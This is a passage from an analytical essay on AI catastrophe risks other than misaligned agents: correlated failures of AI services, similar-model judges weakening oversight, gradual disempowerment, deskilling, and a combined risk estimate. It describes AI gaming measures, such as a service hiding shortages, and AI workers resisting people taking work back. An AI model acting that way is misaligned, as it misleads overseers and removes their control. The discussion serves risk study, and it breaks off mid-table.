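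The model is crude because real faults often hit only some of the services. It also doesn't give the value of β for AI systems, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Programs written separately

The best-known experiment on this question used ordinary software. Some engineers had hoped to make critical programs reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among their outputs decides the result. This works extremely well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

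Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

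In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same test case 1,255 times. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all occurred in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. All four had made the same understandable mistake in a hard part of the problem, and the specification had not misled them.

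Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one small problem and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many agents made the same geometry error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

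When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. Voting removed unusual errors but not those that programs shared. About a third of the groups still failed on some cases, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each, nearly as many as the 419 joint failures found within each programming language.

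In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that improvement. Varying the model's instructions made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. This is a bad sign for emergencies, when services are most likely to receive such inputs.

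### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Most AI services in 2026 use language models directly, so the models' errors in answering questions matter as much as their errors in writing programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

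Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. That 20% may include weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, but it still means that applicants can't rely on a second firm to correct the first firm's mistake.

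#### When models judge models

Drexler's critics have to recognise a bad answer when another system produces it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether similar models judge each other too kindly. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't count two models as alike just because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, has the form

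$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

The agreement measure κ is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they agree completely. Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 92%, κ is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, and six of every ten mistakes each model makes are shared with the other.

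Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A hospital that uses one family of models both to draft orders and to check them can expect the checking model to be similarly lenient.

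Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they compared only models from different developers. They call for more research into the cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that a different brand is weak evidence that two models are independent, because companies train on much of the same public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks.

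#### How many independent opinions?

Statisticians have a convenient way to express how much correlation costs. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.44 among six leading models on one test of judgement, so the six were worth only 1.9 independent ones. However many similar models someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) got much the same result with a panel of nine, which was worth about 2.2 and did not clearly beat its best member. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically why adding equally correlated models need not bring the chance of error down to zero.

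People make correlated errors too, so AI models should be compared with a group of people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, five models at 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while five people at 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8. The gap may be smaller than this, because the human figure comes from other research with different questions, and a truly surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But if the estimated gap is roughly right, replacing five human checkers with five models could make each check more accurate and still leave fewer independent opinions.

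How the hospital combines its checks also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote discards a correct answer when too few models give it. The hospital's rule that any one service can stop an order lets a correct objection count even when the other services miss the problem, but it also gives the pharmacist more false alarms to sort out.

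In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, but the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. A hospital could therefore add a cheaper open-weight model as a critic because it fails differently, though it would be less accurate on some tasks. This supports Drexler's emphasis on diversity, but buyers would have to choose models for how they fail, and at present they mostly choose the best model they can afford.

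### Clouds, networks and PHP

Services built on unrelated models can also fail together if they depend on the same ordinary software. In June 2025, a faulty update to the rules that control access to Google Cloud spread around the world within seconds and crashed the software that read it. Some services from the internet company Cloudflare also failed because one of its storage products relied on Google, a dependency that many of its customers had no reason to suspect.

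Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025. According to Amazon, two automated programs that update internet addresses interfered with each other and deleted the address of an important database service in Virginia. Other Amazon services depended on that database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The messaging app Signal, the social network Snapchat and several British banks all had trouble that day. Microsoft's cloud had a shorter outage nine days later, after a faulty configuration change. On 18 November, a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated traffic grew too large for the software that reads it, and parts of its network failed for several hours. ChatGPT and Claude were both hard to reach, so someone who paid for Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both.

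None of these failures began with an attack, but attackers could exploit the flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported that PHP's maintainers issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, after security researchers had found them with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organizations that temporarily restricted access to their sites as a precaution. Five days after the repairs, SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had found mass attacks.

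In all these cases, β was close to 1 for anyone whose services shared the faulty part. Using models from five companies would not have protected a hospital if all five ran in the Amazon region that failed. AI that finds flaws in shared software can reduce this risk if defenders learn of the flaws first, as they just about did with PHP.

### Measuring correlation in systems already in use

Most of the studies of language models use exam questions and contest problems, so β for the hospital's services could be higher or lower than they suggest. The hospital could measure β by occasionally inserting a fake order with a known mistake, recording which services caught it, and having the pharmacist remove any fake orders that got through. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to their displays.

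Two services that each miss 1% of bad orders would both miss about 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, and about 11 in 10,000 if β were 0.1. A large chain of hospitals could get through 10,000 planted orders in a year, which should be enough to make the difference clear. The planted orders should include strange ones, such as a sudden epidemic or a supplier that has changed its units, because the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested failed together most often on extreme inputs.

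Comparing services two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model that used the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be from 3% to 8%. Mistakes in an answer key can also make models appear to fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of numerical estimates and found that such mistakes explained little of the shared error. Testers should therefore count how often all the services fail at once, as well as how often each pair does.

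Such tests can reveal dangerous correlation but can't prove that services are almost perfectly independent. Butler and Finelli make this point about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95% confident that all five of the hospital's checks fail together less than once in 10 billion orders, testers would need about 30 billion trials without a joint failure. A supplier that promises such a figure must have assumed independence in its calculation.

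Planted errors also won't reveal a shared cloud or network. To find one, engineers have to switch off one component at a time in a planned drill and count how many services stop. Regulators could also require that every serious error be reported with the exact version of the model behind it. If forty hospitals each report one strange overdose, the cases may look like bad luck until somebody notices that all forty hospitals used the same version.

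### From an outage to a catastrophe

The outages of 2025 were expensive and widely disruptive, but they came nowhere near causing mass death. They lasted hours, and people noticed them immediately. Other clouds and most essential machinery kept working, and no enemy took advantage of the outages. Several of these conditions would probably have to change together for an outage to become a catastrophe.

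Some services have no manual fallback when their software fails. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 compares the output of two programs that control parts of its wings. If the programs disagree for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew can still land safely using backup procedures. A railway system in Sweden turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. These designs work because there is a safe state to go to. A hospital can return to telephones and paper for a few days if its staff still know how, but an electricity grid has no equivalent of a red signal. Comparing two programs also gives no warning when both make the same mistake, because their outputs then agree.

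**Tight coupling** means that one failure quickly causes others because there is little time or stock in between. Suppose a hospital keeps ten days' supply of drugs, and good AI forecasts let it manage safely with two. Either stock would last through a 15-hour outage, but in a five-day outage the smaller one would run out, leaving the hospital without drugs for three days. The more reliable the service has been, the more sensible the smaller stock looks. An outage can also disable the tools needed to recover from it. During the November outage, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to the control panel they needed to reroute their traffic. If companies come to depend on AI agents to diagnose outages, and those agents run on the cloud that has failed, recovery could take much longer.

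**An attack during the failure** can prevent the recovery that normally limits the damage. An attacker could wait for a fault they didn't cause and then hit the backup, or attack a power grid while the security services that watch it are down.

A silent error is harder to notice than an outage, because the services keep running and give wrong answers. But even a severe error would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe if it affected only medicine. If a shared dosing error affected a million patients a day worldwide and killed 1% of them, it would kill 10,000 people a day. At that rate it would take 27 years to kill 100 million, and doctors would notice long before then. Military warning systems leave much less time to catch an error. If rival countries' systems used similar models and misread the same harmless event as an attack, leaders might have only minutes to discover the mistake.

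Electricity, water and food are the other main concern, because so much else depends on them. These industries still have local equipment, separate operators and people who can run much of it by hand, which is probably the main reason software failures have not yet led to mass deaths. Companies could gradually lose that protection, even if their AI services have no goals of their own, by all adopting the same few models and letting manual procedures lapse to save money. To prevent this, a government would have to make grid and water companies practise working without AI for days at a time, and pay for the drills even in years when nothing fails.

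## Handing decisions to AI step by step

A water company that lets its manual procedures lapse also loses the people who could judge whether the software is running the network well. An organization can lose control of its decisions in the same way. Suppose a hospital's AI ordering services work as intended for ten years. In the first year a pharmacist checks every order, but by the third year only the large ones. The hospital then stops replacing pharmacists who retire, because those who remain have little to do. In the tenth year the director wonders whether the services are buying the right things, and the only way to find out is to ask another AI service. The hospital has lost control even though no system malfunctioned or sought power and nobody attacked it.

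Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step handover of decisions to AI across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that it could become permanent, and that it could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended. The argument is mainly about institutions, so it depends on why institutions serve people.

### Why institutions serve people

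People deliberately influence institutions when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people's work and cooperation, and tend to fail if they neglect the people who supply it. This source of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

In the economy, shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers earn that money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, but AI could take over nearly all mental work. Much less money would then reach people as wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Companies would switch to AI because their competitors do, and because they can copy a trained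 system at once while a person takes years to train. Students and employers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would offer little reassurance.

Governments answer to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The best historical evidence for this comes from "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, even if nobody in it planned to seize power. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them.

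The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI that writes, recommends and passes on ideas could keep a harmful idea spreading. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Reports about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave like it. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it entertaining.

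Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can shift the burden to the healthy one. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could make up for the economy's failure by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying that government and shaping public opinion.

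People might not feel that anything was wrong. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose, with invented figures, that people direct 99% of all spending and AI systems direct 1%. People's spending then grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' spending by 20%:

| Year | People's spending, compared with the start | Share of all spending that people direct |
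|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 99% |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 82% |
| 30 | 2.4 times | 50% |
| 40 | 3.3 times | 18% |
| 60 | 5.9 times | 1% |

People keep getting richer as they hand decisions to AI, and no clear event marks the year they lose their majority. They could also lose power in absolute terms if AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy until many people could not afford necessities.

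The table is based on very different growth rates lasting 60 years. It also counts spending by AI systems as lost to people, although the systems would at first spend on behalf of owners who could change their instructions. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But entrepreneurs are also people, so the example is better evidence of how power moves than of whether machines could hold it.

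### Bad measures, competition, shocks and dependence

People can also lose control because the measures they rely on stop reflecting what they used to. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but much less well for helping Bob work out whether he should. AI would widen this gap by trying far more strategies than people can. A police force might then improve its crime figures by suppressing complaints, and a company might raise its profits by manipulating customers. People would correct the measures for a while, until the job became too complicated and they handed it to AI that was also pursuing a measurable target. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

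Bounded services are particularly exposed to this problem, because a bounded task needs a measure of success. If the hospital scores a service on reported shortages, the service can score well by steering wards towards substitutes before anyone files a report. A budget and a deadline limit how far the service can go but don't correct the measure. Christiano presents the problem as a consequence of failing to make AI do what people intend, so progress on alignment should reduce it, though the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain.

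Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, concentrates on competition. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "production web":

1. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that refuse fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster.
3. Together they can mine, build and manufacture without any input from outside.
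4. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court.
5. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid falling behind, and the ending is the same each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front. Correcting or closing one company would not stop the production web, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

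The story's weak point is that the companies' real objectives have become opaque and no longer match what people want. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would presumably object to destroying their drinking water. Such companies might still destroy it together if each did only a little of the damage, as with ordinary pollution, but governments regulate pollution, and a slow process gives them many chances to act. The production web therefore seems to need either misaligned systems or a very long failure to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later essay in which Critch puts a 50% chance on people gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. That is a personal judgement, and the story alone doesn't justify so high a figure.

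In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a further shock makes them collapse permanently. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is nearly universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these. Her account explains how a slow process could end suddenly, and how misuse and technical failures could contribute to it. But it is hard to test, because she does not say how anyone would recognise the critical threshold before crossing it.

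Russell's enfeeblement problem is that people would lose their main reason to become competent if machines did all the work. He estimates that human beings have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because everything would have fallen apart if they hadn't. He recommends E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everybody and hardly anyone does anything useful.

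Russell thinks a well-designed machine would understand that people don't want to become helpless, so it would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. But someone who asks the machine for help all day gives it plenty of evidence that they want help. A company selling a machine that sometimes refuses might also lose customers to a competitor whose machine never does.

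Non-agentic AI would slow this process down because a person has to act on each prediction, but it would not slow it much if people came to act on every prediction without thinking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It lists non-agentic AI as a remedy for risks that come from AI systems themselves, but for structural risks it recommends studying and regulating the wider system.

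### Can leaders keep the important decisions?

Drexler argues in chapter 27 of his report that competition gives leaders little reason to hand their most important choices to AI. He expects AI to take over tactical decisions where seconds matter, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. A strategy guides action for years, so its quality matters more than the speed of choosing it. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also propose several excellent options and let a person choose. A leader with very little time could still pick one by instinct.

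A strategy that people choose slowly can include very fast responses. For example, American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. Drexler adds that handing increasingly high-level decisions to AI would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

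This is a strong reply to the idea that competition must eventually remove people from every decision, and it fits what is generally known about people with power. It is less convincing about whether their choices would still matter, because many tactical decisions can settle a strategic one. If the hospital's services choose the cheapest supplier every day, the local supplier may close after three years, leaving the director unable to buy locally. Much also depends on who draws up the list of options. Drexler wants advisers that describe costs and risks without trying to win approval for a particular choice, but accepts that competition may favour more seductive advice.

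His argument is also more reassuring for leaders than for everyone else. A president could keep making every strategic decision and still need citizens less each year, as AI took over their jobs and generated the tax revenue their work once provided. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this loss of citizens' influence, which chapter 27 does not address.

### Would well-behaved AI warn people?

If AI systems are honest and understand society well, they should foresee gradual disempowerment and warn people about it. Drexler imagines design services that look for a proposal's risks and perverse consequences and report them to users and regulators. Such reports would help against dangers that people have missed. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that missing information is the main difficulty, because people can see a problem and still fail to coordinate against it.

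Suppose a region has 20 hospitals, and each can save $1 million a year by no longer training pharmacists. Each hospital that stops costs every hospital in the region, itself included, $100,000 a year in lost emergency cover. Whatever the others do, a hospital gains $900,000 a year by stopping. But if all 20 stop, each saves $1 million and loses $2 million, so each ends up $1 million a year worse off than if none had stopped. An honest AI adviser could explain this perfectly to every director, and each would still have a reason to stop training pharmacists.

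The directors need an agreement, and AI might make one easier to reach. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Twenty hospitals with one regulator could probably reach an agreement. Rival countries would find it much harder, because each would fear that the other was secretly continuing to hand decisions to AI.

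A warning system also needs someone to assess the combined effect of many services, with the power to act on the findings. A hundred reports might each correctly conclude that one new ordering service was safe, even if the services together were dangerous.

### People may fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster almost without opposition. He thinks they treat technology as the main force in history and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Among the mechanisms he finds missing are:

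- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe about AI, as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank.
- **Organised resistance.** English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters organised in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them to organise.
- **Lock-in.** Early choices about technology and law can be hard to undo, as with the width of railway tracks.
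- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so AI will spread through them at different speeds.

Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect AI to transform everything.

He slightly overstates his case, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and stronger democratic processes. But he argues persuasively that a smooth slide in every country at once is unlikely, and Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect one.

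Even if people resist, they may not keep control. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Gradual disempowerment would remove that need, so resistance is likely to be most effective early. Lock-in can also make delegation harder to undo. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries hold back on delegation, the strongest economies will be those whose people have the least influence. A violent conflict over AI could itself be a catastrophe.

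### Delegation so far

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives. It used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort an individual user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

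Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write romantic messages in full, with instructions on when to send them. A few later regretted sending these messages and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They regard these figures as minimums because most people don't come back to report a regret.

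Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which is more worrying than how often those conversations occurred. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. These findings are a problem for Russell's machine, which learns from behaviour, and for Drexler's proposal to guide services with models of human approval, because short-term approval may favour answers that leave people less in charge.

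Such cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the AI, the users or the mix of people giving feedback had changed. The study is also only indirect evidence about society. Someone who lets Claude write a love letter still has a job and a vote, and the problem was least common in technical work, where people are delegating much of the economic work to AI.

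#### Losing a skill

Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not be disempowering. Most sailors can no longer navigate by the stars, and satellite navigation serves them better. The loss matters if people need the skill to judge what the AI is doing, or to take over from it.

Doctors may quickly lose skill at a task once AI helps them with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the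 fall. It also does not show whether the doctors would recover their skill if they stopped using AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. Skill loss therefore seems to depend partly on how people use AI, so better habits and better products could reduce it. But the study measured one short session, and a company under pressure to finish may not give its staff time to work the slower way.

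#### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah is deliberately handing prescribing decisions to AI in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that since October an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews prescriptions after the system issues them, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

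Each stage can miss rare errors. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A system that made a serious error once in 1,000 prescriptions would still have a 61% chance of making none in those 500. If it then issued 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor checked 50, it would make about one serious error a week, and the doctor would take about 20 weeks on average to find one.

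That is probably acceptable for acne creams. The same stages would not be nearly strict enough for a drug that can kill, but officials may be tempted to copy a procedure that has worked. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. For now, the state could end the acne pilot and patients could go back to their doctors, so people have not lost control.

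#### Code at Google and targets in Iran

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). These figures suggest that this leading AI company had not yet handed its work over to AI. But the percentage doesn't measure how much the person does. It could stay at 88% even if someone's part in a typical change shrank from an hour of design to a minute of approval.

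The same uncertainty is far more serious in war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

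Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so the time a human has for each decision depends on staffing. In a hypothetical case with 50 officers on duty around the clock, each target could get 72 minutes of one officer's time, but with five officers it could get only about seven. Outdated intelligence could have caused the same deaths without any AI, so the strike is weak evidence that AI made the fatal mistake. The campaign's pace is better evidence that people can keep formal authority over a decision while having little time to use it.

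### Taking decisions back

Delegation is much less dangerous if people can reverse it. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how reversing it might become impossible. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done. The AI workers could also stop people from taking the work back. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the change, and most of them would be AI systems. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already treats harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a feature of systemic risk.

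Most delegation lies somewhere between the Utah pilot and Christiano's example:

| Question | Acne prescriptions in Utah | The hospital after ten years | An economy that AI mostly runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can still do the work? | Many doctors | A few older pharmacists | Almost nobody |
| How soon could people take over? | Within days | After months or years | Perhaps never completely |
| Who could prevent it? | Nobody, if the state decides to stop | Managers who need the savings | Most companies and governments, and perhaps the AI |

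The hospital becomes less able to take work back from AI even if its software never changes. If a tenth of the remaining pharmacists who can work without AI leave each year and nobody replaces them, half will have gone in under seven years and 90% in about 22. The hospital could measure this with a yearly drill like the one for grid and water companies, in which staff order drugs without AI for a week and the hospital records how long the work takes and how many mistakes they make. Steady results would show that the hospital could still take the work back, but if the number of staff needed for the drill doubled every few years, it would be losing that option.

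Planted mistakes, like the fake orders that test the hospital's services, could also show whether leaders still make real choices. The director's advisers could occasionally rank a seriously flawed plan first among five, then reveal the flaw before anyone carried it out. A director who usually noticed the flaw would be exercising judgement. If the director nearly always approved the top-ranked plan, removing them would change very little, and the authority that chapter 27 of Drexler's report describes would be only formal.

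For whole countries, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track AI's involvement in lobbying, since lobbying can turn economic power into political power. A fall in labour's share from 60% to 40% would be a serious warning if laws also began to favour AI companies over voters, but less alarming if voters could still get taxes on those companies raised and collected.

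The most direct evidence that people can take decisions back from AI would be cases where they do so after something goes wrong, even when they have to give something up. Minab could become such a case. If the Pentagon's inquiry finds that too much reliance on AI was to blame, commanders could give officers more time for each target and accept fewer strikes a day. If they instead kept the same pace for fear that an enemy would not slow down, they would still have the legal power to change course, but competition would have made that power very hard to use.

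## How much of the total risk the choice moves

Misuse, concentrated control, common-cause failure and gradual disempowerment would all remain risks if developers avoided building AI agents. How much that choice would reduce the total risk depends on how large these four risks are compared with the danger from misaligned agents, and on whether avoiding agents makes any of them worse. Nobody has measured these quantities, but working out how they combine is simple and shows which disagreements matter most.

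Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of a catastrophe by route *i* over some long period, such as the rest of this century. If the routes are independent, the world escapes only by escaping each of them, so the total risk is

$$R = 1-\prod_i (1-r_i).$$

The share moved is the fraction of this total that changing the paradigm removes:

$$\text{share moved} = \frac{R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}}.$$

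### A worked example

Suppose the risk is 10% from misaligned agents, 4% from misuse, 4% from concentrated control, 1% from common-cause failure and 5% from gradual disempowerment. These inputs are invented. The chance of escaping all five is 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.780, so *R* is 22.0%. (Adding the five gives 24%, which is slightly too high because it counts some worlds twice.)

If a new paradigm removes nine tenths of the risk from agents, that risk falls from 10% to 1% and the total risk, *R*, falls from 22% to 14.2%, a reduction of about 35%. The total falls by only 7.8 points, compared with 9 for the risk from agents, because some of the worlds that avoid a catastrophe from agents suffer one of the other catastrophes instead. Even a paradigm that removed the risk from agents completely would reduce the total by only 39%.

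Developers may also drift back to agents, as Ngo and Gwern expect. If the new paradigm holds with probability 0.6, and the old risk returns in full when it doesn't, the choice moves 0.6 × 35%, or about 21%, of the total risk. If the new paradigm, when it holds, also raises the risk from misuse to 6% and the risk from concentrated control to 5%, that share falls to about 14%.

The choice affects a much larger share of the total risk for someone who thinks misaligned agents are much more dangerous. If they put the risk from misaligned agents at 50% and assume full adoption and no side effects, the same nine-tenths cut in that risk removes about 69% of the total.

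| Assumptions | Total risk before | Total risk after | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
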